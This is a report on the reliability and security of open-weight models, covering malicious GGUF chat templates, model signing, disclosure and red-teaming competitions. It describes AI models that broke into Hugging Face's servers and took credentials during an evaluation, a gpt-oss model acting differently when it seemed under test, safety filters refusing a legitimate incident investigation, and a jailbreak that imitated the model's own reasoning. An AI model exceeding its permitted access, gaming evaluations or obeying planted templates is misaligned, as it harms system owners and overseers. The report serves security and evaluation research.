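Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five with malicious GGUF files. The templates in these files contained instructions for the model to make an agent run an outside program, or to show users a command that would infect their computers. Two of the files also contained a Windows program that steals passwords, although loading the model did not start it. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, although the headline counts these downloads as victims.

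The two files with the password stealer came from the same account, which uploaded them with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates with harmful ones on 26 November. Someone who checked a template on the first day and kept loading the newest version would have received the harmful one. Pinning the reviewed commit would have prevented this.

Some models need custom Python code to load. Hugging Face's libraries normally refuse to run such code unless the user allows it. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino) reported three flaws that let a malicious repository bypass this safeguard in Diffusers, the company's library for image-generation models.

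ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a repository that had no weights but included loading code that stole credentials. Hugging Face gave no warning about the repository, but disabled it and 12 related ones the same day. The security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Datasets can also come with code, such as a script that downloads and unpacks the examples, or a configuration file that the loading software treats as a template. Anyone who loads such a dataset runs its publisher's code, as does a hosting platform that processes it on its own servers. These files are usually short enough for a person to read, so an organisation can review them at one commit and check only the changes when it updates to a later one.

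### Hashes, signatures and safe contents

Whether a file arrived unaltered, who published it and whether it is safe are separate questions.

| Question | How to check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the file arrive unaltered? | Compute its hash and compare it with the publisher's | Whether the original was safe |
| Who published it? | Verify the publisher's digital signature | Whether the publisher is honest and competent |
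| Are the contents safe? | Scan the files, read the code and test the model in isolation | Anything that the scans, readers and tests missed |

A harmful file can have a correct hash, because checking the hash only confirms that the file was downloaded intact. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found, but KIberblick discovered that a model still available on Ollama, another model-hosting site, had the same hash as one of the malicious files.

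A hash also needs a trustworthy source. If an attacker takes over a website and replaces both a file and its published hash, the two will match. A signature solves this problem if the publisher creates it outside the website and users already know which identity to expect.

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash for every file and signs the list of hashes. The recipient computes the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks whose signature it is. If anyone has altered a file on the list, the check fails.

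To sign files, publishers used to need a secret key that they had to protect for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them log in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and issues a short-lived certificate. It recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). The main public collections of Python, JavaScript and Java packages have adopted it.

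Model publishers are further behind in signing their files. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue in a format designed for models, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures at download "remains manual", and a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) says that publishers on open platforms rarely sign a whole release. They often sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which an attacker can then change without invalidating the signature. Neither paper counts how many public models have signatures.

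Signatures are also of little use for checking compressed copies, because someone other than the developer usually makes the copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the maker of a copy can sign it, but this shows only who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful, an outsider would have to compress the original again and get exactly the same file.

Researchers looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded everything needed to rebuild the files exactly. Only 19 of the model cards stated which release of llama.cpp had made the files. By comparison, other people can exactly rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

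The missing information may be easy to supply. In a trial on four repositories, the model cards did not give enough detail to reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format. After Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight compressed files they tried. Even an exact match would not reveal a fault or an attack in the original weights.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

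In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a server that processed uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation.

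OpenAI's later technical report, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, found that the models ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer files the models reached were solutions to cybersecurity tests in five datasets. That figure covers only customer files, not the full extent of the intrusion.

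Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it found its published software packages clean. Users largely have to trust the company about the public models and datasets, although someone with an older copy could compare its hash with the current file's. A signature made outside the platform would have let new users check too.

The company closed both routes by which the dataset had run code, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the controls on its server clusters and set up alerts that reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens and look for unusual activity on their accounts.

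### GLM-5.2 and the investigation

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried to do this with leading closed models through their operators' services. Safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, instead of the days it would normally expect. Neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in the log left its systems. The company recommends that other organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

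This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders when a hosted service refuses, but it is only one case. Hugging Face has more computing power and expertise than most attack victims, and its business depends on open models. It published no comparison of GLM-5.2's analysis with another model's. Operators of closed models could also remove much of the problem by giving verified investigators access with looser filters. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

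### Dependence on one main host

Much of the software that uses open models downloads them from Hugging Face automatically. If the July intruder had replaced the files of a few popular models, every program set to load the newest version could have downloaded the altered files. A long outage could also stop a company from setting up new servers, even if its existing ones kept working.

Ownership is another concern. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and promised to keep the platform open. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA also publishes models, so other developers would depend on a competitor to distribute theirs. According to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental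 distribution point for AI" and use it to harm rivals.

Relying on one main host has advantages too. Düzgün could search almost all publicly available open models in one place, and Hugging Face could cut off all five malicious repositories within days.

Mirrors, which are copies of a repository on other sites, keep a model available if the main host fails, closes or deletes it. They also give users a second place to check a file's hash. But corrections and withdrawals have to reach every mirror too, as the malicious file left on Ollama showed.

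An organisation can get much of the benefit by keeping a private mirror. KIberblick advises recording the commit and hash of each version the organisation has checked, and giving staff exactly that file. Someone still has to watch the original repository for corrections and security warnings, as with any pinned version.

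## How outsiders find, report and check faults

Outsiders found many of the faults described so far, including the missing end token in Phi-4 and the links to illegal images in LAION-5B. They can test open weights without the publisher's help, but only the publisher can change the official files.

### From a wrong answer to a confirmed repair

Suppose a pharmacist runs an open-weight model and notices that it recommends too high a dose when someone asks in Portuguese. One bad answer could be chance, so the pharmacist sets the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, and asks again. The operator of a closed model might change it between attempts, but with downloaded weights the pharmacist can repeat the test on the same files a year later, and a colleague elsewhere can try it on the same commit.

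To find the cause, the pharmacist first changes the compression, the template and the serving software one at a time. If the error persists, researchers can examine the model's internal signals.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs are useful, and that some hosted services hide them. If a hosted model that screens messages for harmful content returns only "safe" or "unsafe", a tester can measure its performance at only one level of strictness. With the probabilities, the tester can work out how many harmful messages the model would catch, and how many harmless ones it would block, at any level.

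An outsider cannot tell from the weights which text taught the model the wrong dose. Finding that text requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. Errors in Thinking Machines' Inkling are even harder to trace because, according to Axios, its final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. If Inkling and Kimi made the same mistake, an outsider could suspect that Inkling had learned it from that data but could not check.

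A useful report gives the commit, the serving software and its settings, the exact question and how often the error occurs, so other users can confirm the fault before the publisher replies. When corrected weights come out, a pharmacist who reported a wrong dose can ask both versions the same question. Asking about other medicines also helps, since the new training may have corrected only the dose in the report.

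### What users discuss on model pages

The most visible place to report a fault is the public discussion section of a model's page. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied these discussions on Hugging Face. They chose 38 models with at least 50 threads each, then randomly sampled 331 threads about text models and 331 about multimodal models, which also handle material such as images or audio. Two people labelled the topics by hand, and one thread could have several labels.

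| Topic | Text models | Multimodal models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to download a gated model | 69 | 16 |
| Requests for a permanent identifier to cite | 42 | 5 |
| Installing the model on a computer or server | 25 | 35 |
| Calling the model from code | 21 | 40 |
| Documentation | 17 | 26 |
| Disappointing quality of output | 7 | 46 |
| Clearly abnormal output, such as garbled text | 13 | 9 |
| Other bugs | 8 | 6 |
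| Bias or excessive moderation | 3 | 1 |

People mostly wanted to obtain a model and get it running. Abnormal output and other bugs together account for 36 of the 781 labels, about 5%. This understates how many faults users found, because some documentation threads report broken example code, and some complaints about quality may describe real defects.

A few popular models also affect the results. Seven of the 21 text models belong to Meta's gated Llama family, which explains most of the requests for permission. One altered version of Alibaba's image-editing model, made by the user Phr00t, accounts for 31 of the 53 threads about quality.

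Discussion pages are good for finding faults that break a single answer, such as garbled text, which a user can see at a glance. They are poor for finding faults that appear only in a pattern. For example, someone has to compare many answers to discover that a model rates job applicants with foreign names lower. The four threads about bias or moderation therefore do not show that such problems are rare.

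### Proposed changes and posted scores

On Hugging Face, a user can also propose a change to a file, which the repository's owner can accept or reject. Liu and colleagues excluded these proposals from their study. The proposals suit readable files such as templates and settings, like those in the reports on Phi-4 and gpt-oss. An outsider who has trained a fault out of a model will usually publish the result as a derived model and leave users to decide whether to trust it.

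Some users test models themselves and post the results. *Spark-X2.5 Math Reasoning*, a post on a model's page, reports results for two small models on three sets of mathematics problems. It also compares runs on Intel and NVIDIA hardware and looks for signs that the models had seen the questions during training. A post like this is more useful than a score alone because readers can repeat the test or look for mistakes in it.

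Twelve threads in the sample discussed standard tests, and about half of those described trouble reproducing a reported score. One user measured 66.64 where the expected figure was 68.4. A different prompt or setting could explain a gap of that size, so the gap is a reason to ask the developer for its test script rather than accuse the developer of inflating the score.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss competition

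According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025 and on the same day opened a red-teaming competition for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, with $500,000 in prizes. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Turkmenportal (2025) reports that each team of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, and that ten winners would share the money equally.

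An entry could describe up to five previously unreported faults. According to *Red-Teaming Challenge*, an event listing, teams had to explain their strategy, tools and threat analysis, and upload their findings as datasets in a standard format. They could add a program that reproduced the results. These rules made the entries much easier to check than a screenshot of a bad answer on social media.

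The competition attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The prize money therefore averaged less than $850 per entry, and most teams received nothing.

Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for AI governance, won one of the ten prizes, for its work on systems of agents built on the model. Durner received one of the honourable mentions at the competition's closing workshop for finding that the model behaved differently when it appeared to be under evaluation (*Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*). If a model does that, its test results may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

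Charles Ye and a teammate got past gpt-oss's safeguards by putting text into the user's message that imitated the model's own reasoning about its rules. To find out why this worked, Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, they trained a classifier on the model's internal signals to recognise which role a piece of text came from, such as the user or the model itself. The classifier labelled the planted text as the model's own reasoning. With a closed model, they could have shown that the attack worked, but they could not have examined the internal signals to find out why.

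Durner's account of the workshop mentions no resulting change to gpt-oss-20b. The findings could help developers train later models, but they came too late to affect the decision to publish this one, because the competition began after the weights were public. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes the competition as part of a wider change in how the field evaluates models amid rapid product releases.

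An earlier competition of this kind took place at the hacking conference DEF CON, where contestants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a winner explains that a panel of judges assessed each reported flaw. Contestants could use a web page or Inspect, a testing program from the British government's AI institute. The winner found Inspect's automatic testing very helpful.

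### Thinking Machines' disclosure policy and grants

Thinking Machines separates security reports from safety reports. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in its own systems, such as a way to read another customer's data. The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith. If someone else sues them, it promises to make it known that their work was authorised. It pays no rewards, and researchers must keep their findings confidential until they and the company agree on how to disclose them.

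The policy excludes safety problems in the models; the company gives a separate email address for reporting them. Someone who finds that Inkling gives dangerous advice therefore cannot rely on the policy's legal promise. This matters less for open weights than for a hosted service, because a researcher can test a downloaded copy without accessing the company's systems.

The company pays for research in another way. In Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service. The suggested topics include:

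- training a model to defend computer systems without making it much better at attacking them
- finding hazardous material in training data without discarding too much ordinary science
- building safeguards that survive further training
- estimating the worst that someone could do with published weights

OpenAI's competition rewarded finished reports about one model, while these grants pay for longer work on open-weight models in general. Some of that work could explain why a whole class of safeguards fails. The credits cover only computing on the company's own service, so researchers need another source for their salaries.

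The conditions limit how independent the research can be. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require participants to get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions the company. If a grant holder found a serious fault in Inkling, the company could delay or prevent a paper about it. A researcher who downloads Inkling and pays for their own computing doesn't need this approval. The terms also exclude government employees outside academic institutions, which would rule out staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

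The grants would be more useful for scrutiny if the company checked only for confidential information and dangerous details before giving approval, and had to answer within a fixed time.

### Private reports

Security researchers have spent about three decades developing coordinated disclosure. A person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company prepares a fix, and both sides publish the details once users can install it. If the flaw affects several companies, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them release their fixes together.

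Reporting flaws in AI systems is much less organised. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know which systems existed or which one to use. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms required four answers, while the form from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, required 18 to 20. Developers said they needed to know a model's version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

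A publisher may also reject a report because it does not consider the reported behaviour a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities in AI companies' disclosure policies. When the policies mentioned attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its training data, they accepted reports of them more than 80% of the time. But seven companies excluded some problems on the grounds that they resulted from expected model behaviour. This is reasonable for a known limit described in the model card, but it can leave someone who finds harmful behaviour with nowhere to report it.

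OpenAI has since set up a separate bounty programme for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Other flaws still need different treatment. Reporting that a model generates images of child abuse, for example, may require evidence that is illegal to possess, yet only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets someone send one report to several developers, databases and security bodies. It has six required questions and shows further ones only when they apply. This could save reporters a lot of repeated work, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool does not yet handle faults that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, and many faults in open weights spread this way.

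### Disclosure when nobody can update every copy

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can fix the product and get the fix to users before the details are public. The trick Ye's team found also worked on OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI could protect every o4-mini user at once, but everyone with a copy of gpt-oss-20b would have to apply a fix themselves.

A reporter could warn a few large hosting companies in private, but a warning to thousands of strangers would soon become public. Publishing the details informs both the people who need a correction and those who want to exploit the fault. Many old copies will stay vulnerable however long the reporter waits.

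The harm from publishing a fault depends on what an attacker can already do. Someone misusing their own copy of a model gains little from a prompt that gets past its safeguards, because they can remove the model's refusals with a small amount of further training. Publication is riskier when the target is somebody else's product. A person who wants to manipulate a bank's chatbot cannot retrain the model inside it, so such a prompt lets them do something they couldn't do before.

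People who report faults should choose how to disclose them based on the type of fault. They can publish an error in a chat template immediately, since secrecy only keeps users from fixing it. For a trick that works on other people's products, it makes sense to warn the developer and the main hosting companies, set a publication date, and then publish a description with advice on defences but no ready-made attacks. A method for getting a model to help with biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish.

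OpenAI's gpt-oss competition collected reproducible findings as datasets. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which tested a closed model, instead required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found. The programme admitted only vetted applicants and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the model answer five dangerous biology questions. The agreement gives OpenAI time to repair the model, but outsiders cannot check how serious the findings were or whether the repair worked.

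### Checking developers' claims

Outsiders also test what developers claim about their models. In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and called it "the world's top open-source model". VentureBeat reports that other testers soon struggled to reproduce its scores.

Enigrand's post on the model's page, *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, reposted a timeline from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company first tested the public weights and found them worse than the Llama model Shumer had started from. It then received access to a private service, which performed much better but still fell short of the claims. The company could not tell which model the service was running. Later uploads of the weights also did worse than the private service.

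Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data, then admitted that the advertised scores had not been reproducible, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. Because the weights were public, people could easily test the claim, and the model they downloaded did not perform as Shumer had claimed, whatever was running on the private service.

In 2026, IQuestLab reported that its model IQuest-Coder-V1 solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Outsiders found that the test environment still contained each project's later history, including the human programmers' solutions, and that the model had looked some of them up. IQuestLab repeated the test in a corrected environment and got 76.2%, or 26 fewer problems, according to the paper *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

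IQuestLab had published records of how the model worked on each problem, which helped outsiders find the cause. With only the weights, they would have had to rerun the whole test and might have repeated the mistake. The research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it avoids this mistake by deleting everything in a project's history after the date of the original fault report.

Showing that a model saw test questions during training is harder when its training data is secret. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had seen them. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 got better at mathematics even when they trained it further with random feedback. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*, these gains disappeared on newly created problems, where only correct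 feedback reliably helped. Wu and colleagues concluded that Qwen2.5 had seen the older test questions in training. The results are strong evidence that the older test was unreliable for Qwen2.5, but the evidence is indirect because they could not search the training data for the questions.

Outsiders can check more when the developer publishes the data too. *K2 Think V2* (2026), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes how the university removed test questions from its final training data, which it published along with the weights and training code. Anyone can search that dataset for questions the university missed. Outside tests can also support a developer's claims as well as refute them. Artificial Analysis tested this model too, and found that its rate of invented answers on one factual test was 52%, compared with 89% for the model it was built from.

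### Who does the work

Much of this work is unpaid. Users write reports in their own time, and most competition entrants earn nothing. Companies also contribute when it helps their business. Unsloth's corrections draw attention to its fine-tuning software, and Holistic AI used its prize to advertise its governance platform. Their findings can still be sound, but for commercial reasons companies tend to focus on models that many customers already use.

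A few models get most of the public attention. Liu and colleagues started with 1,280 models that were among the most liked, most downloaded or trending of their type, and only 60 (4.7%) had at least 50 discussion threads. The millions of less popular models on Hugging Face probably get even less scrutiny, and many derived models may be tested only by their makers.

Some groups of users are also easily overlooked. Several people in the discussions asked for better support for Asian languages, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. A fault that appears only in Khmer or Yoruba may go unreported for years, even in a well-known model. An empty discussion page is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. An organisation that chooses a little-used model should expect to do most of the testing itself.

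## Evidence on whether open release improves reliability and safety

Supporters of open release argue that models improve when anyone can examine them. That argument depends on the answers to four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Do people find more of the faults? | The share of all faults that someone finds, and how long it takes |
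| Do developers fix them sooner? | The time from the first report to a working correction |
| Do the fixes reach users? | The share of copies in use, or of requests, that run on corrected files |
| Does total harm fall? | Accidents and deliberate misuse, compared with what would have happened without the release |

The evidence comes in three kinds. A case shows that something can happen, as when outsiders found the missing end token in Phi-4. A correlation shows that two things tend to go together, possibly because a third thing causes both. A controlled comparison keeps everything except the release the same, so any difference must come from the release. None of the studies of open and closed models described below is a controlled comparison.

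### Many reviewers and software bugs

The argument comes from ordinary software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The American law firm Nixon Peabody writes in a note, *Open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020), that many companies believe open development gives better quality control for this reason.

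Meneely and Williams (2009) tested the idea on the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used change records to identify who had edited each file, then checked whether this was related to known security vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

Files with more developers may have more recorded vulnerabilities for several reasons. A new developer can break an assumption that earlier ones relied on but never wrote down, for instance by adding a second route into a function that skips a safety check. Central, complicated files also tend to have both more developers and more mistakes. And researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that somebody has found, so a busy file may look worse because more people have inspected it. The same figures could therefore appear even if, as Raymond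 expected, having more people look at code helps to find its flaws.

The study therefore found a correlation that fits opposite explanations. It also counted people who changed the code, whereas Linus's Law is mainly about people who read it. The same researchers repeated the analysis in *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* and found similar associations across three open-source products. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not help to choose between the others.

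Publishing code does not ensure that anyone reads it. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in the public code of the encryption library OpenSSL for about two years. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) reports that Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said damaging flaws kept turning up in open code because "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

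An analysis in The Hacker News' *Open Source Vulnerabilities* (2022) found that developers were somewhat better at spotting missing input checks, which usually involve a few lines in one function, than flaws that spread over several functions or look like intended behaviour. One of the harder flaws to spot was loading untrusted stored objects, the weakness that makes pickle files dangerous.

The software evidence on speed of repair is more favourable. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that open-source suppliers patched vulnerabilities sooner than closed-source ones. It also found that public disclosure of a flaw greatly increased a supplier's chance of releasing a patch at any given time. The link between openness and faster patching is again a correlation, since the two groups of suppliers also differ in their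 customers and products.

### What carries over to weights

The evidence from software applies best to the readable files in a release, such as the chat template, where a mistake can be easy to find and fix.

Nobody can read the weights in this way, so outsiders find only the faults their tests trigger. A learned fault resembles the flaws developers often miss in software, because it is spread over many places and may look like normal operation. More testers help, especially if they speak different languages or work in different professions, but each can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

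The open-source approach to repair applies less well to open-weight models, because few people who find a fault that a model learned in training can retrain it, while someone who finds a bug in open-source software can often write the patch.

Developers usually make their own derived models rather than editing the same set of weights in turn. When there are many contributors, the greater risk is therefore that attention will be divided among thousands of versions that few people have tested, not that changes will clash in one file.

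### The case for openness

François and colleagues make a broad case for openness in their report on the Columbia Convening, which brought more than 45 specialists to San Francisco in November 2024. They argue that it can improve safety in three ways:

- Independent researchers can examine a model without relying on the developer's account of it.
- People who use a model can add or repair safeguards for their own setting, without waiting for the developer.
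- Communities with different languages and values can help decide what counts as harmful.

They also argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model. A school, for example, could combine an open model with its own filters, test them together and keep both unchanged until it is ready to update. With a hosted model, the school would depend on the operator's filters and update schedule.

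The report draws a parallel with security tools, which attackers and defenders can both use. It quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. The parallel is imperfect because defenders can fix the known weaknesses that a network scanner finds, but there may be no comparable repair for the harm done with a weapon or an abusive image.

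Mozilla and Columbia University organised and funded the meeting, and several participants worked for organisations that publish open models. The report gives reasons to expect a benefit but does not measure one. It also acknowledges serious gaps, including too few safety tests for languages other than English and weak protection of agents against hidden instructions.

Research that needed weights provides firmer evidence. Google's Gemma Scope, for example, is a public set of tools that break down the internal signals of its Gemma 2 models into features that people can try to interpret. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available at the time. Filters on hosted services can also hinder research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions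 a simulation of human behaviour that had to include abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

These are individual cases, but they are strong evidence because the researchers could not have done the same work by sending questions to a hosted service. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives three reasons why auditors need more than a model's answers: attacks that use the weights are more effective, internal signals help to diagnose problems, and fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), which names full-access audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing these risks.

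A developer can give auditors full access without publishing the weights, by letting them work on a secure copy. AISI recommends such audits before the weights are public. Many of the benefits of access therefore do not require publication. Publication adds independence, because researchers need nobody's permission, the developer cannot end their access, and other people can check their work. This matters because hosted services often restrict outsiders. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine companies selling access to their own models had terms that restricted benchmarking or might discourage independent evaluation.

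### How many publishers report risks

Few open models on Hugging Face had documentation on their risks in June 2024, though one might expect more to have it if openness encouraged careful scrutiny. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, looked at the 700,072 repositories on the site that month. They excluded gated models and those that were not ready for use, which left 456,545. About 15.9% of these (roughly 73,000) had documentation on evaluation, and 2.2% (roughly 10,000) had documentation on risks.

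They then studied 7,902 models that had enough information and whose licences met two common definitions of open source. Developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to describe risks too, even after the researchers allowed for the model's age, size, popularity and other factors. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to come with a description of their risks and limits.

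Both results are correlations. Careful developers may both publish scores and look for risks, so requiring everyone to publish a score would not necessarily make them look for risks. Competition on the leaderboard may have drawn effort away from safety, as the researchers suspect, but many high-scoring entries may also have been quick modifications of other people's models.

The 2.2% figure is not weighted by downloads, and the study excluded gated models, including some well-documented releases by large companies. A missing risk section does not prove that nobody tested the model. The study also has no closed models for comparison. It does show that open release alone rarely produces written warnings, and that a high score is weak evidence that the developer has looked for faults.

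### Speed of repair and reach

The evidence on how quickly models are fixed comes from individual cases, and the faults differed too much to show whether open or closed models are fixed sooner. Microsoft took almost a month to merge an outside correction to Phi-4's tokenizer settings, while Z.ai replaced a faulty template within days. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders criticised the model's behaviour.

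The operator of a closed model has a clear advantage in getting a finished fix to users, because it can replace the model for all of them at once. The size of this advantage depends on how many users of open models update. In the sample of software projects described earlier, only 0.9% of transitions between releases replaced one model with another.

Faster discovery can make up for slower adoption, but only up to a point. Suppose two models each have 1,000 users and the same fault, and compare them over 90 days. Outsiders find the fault in the open model on day 10, and the publisher releases a fix on day 20. On that day 30% of users install it, and the rest never do. For the closed model, someone finds the fault on day 40, and the operator corrects it for everyone on day 50. The number of days that users spend with the fault is:

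Open: 1,000 × 20 + 700 × 70 = 69,000

Closed: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000

The open model's users are worse off overall, even though the fix came out 30 days earlier. About 57% of them would have to install the fix for the totals to be equal. The figures are invented, but they show why the number of faults found, or even the time to a fix, is not enough to tell whether users are safer.

### Pinned copies and hosted models

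The reliability argument for open weights is stronger when the aim is stability. An organisation that stores a model and pins its serving software can run the same files for years. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments that used them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is mostly about risks, counts "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate" among the benefits of open weights.

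Hosted models can change without notice. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosting companies. All nine offered some kind of version name, but only five documented one that customers could pin to a fixed version. Only two published a full list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for instance, used the general name "deepseek-chat" for successive models. None of the nine gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation.

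Abraham and Bucknall's study provides evidence about disclosure, not about how often models change. One person did the scoring, although a second checked the evidence for it. The study left out open-weight models that the developer does not offer as a service, so it does not compare hosted models with downloaded ones.

Choosing a fixed version name may not keep a hosted model's behaviour the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model changed during a study although its identifier did not. In June the model used extended reasoning in 59% of repeated trials, but in the configuration the researchers later used to recover its behaviour, it did so in all of them. One measure of bias fell by half while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the difference. The paper concludes that fixing a model's weights does not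 guarantee that its behaviour stays the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A program sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the program averages several requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. It then shuffles the old and new results many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

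The researchers monitored 189 hosted models from 10 companies for more than four months and detected 37 changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but about three-quarters of the services belonged to five companies that mainly host open models, so the count is not evidence that open models are less stable. The changes do show that customers of a hosting company do not automatically get the stability that open weights make possible. The rate varied between companies, from 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes.

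Some of the changes may have been harmless, such as new hardware that rounds numbers differently, but the method cannot distinguish them from new weights or stronger compression. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that customers should treat each company's version of an open model as a separate service whose speed, limits and reliability change over time.

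Controlling one's own copy therefore provides stability, whether or not many volunteers find bugs. However, a pinned copy also keeps its faults.

### Open and closed models in safety tests

Several studies compare how open and closed models respond to harmful requests. One of the larger ones, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

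The gap is large, and it does not come from a few unusually good closed models. But the groups also differed in size and age, and age matters a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%. Companies that sell access to a model may also spend more on safety training because they are held responsible for what it does. The comparison shows that a buyer choosing at random would probably get a safer model from the closed group, but not that publishing the weights made the open models less safe.

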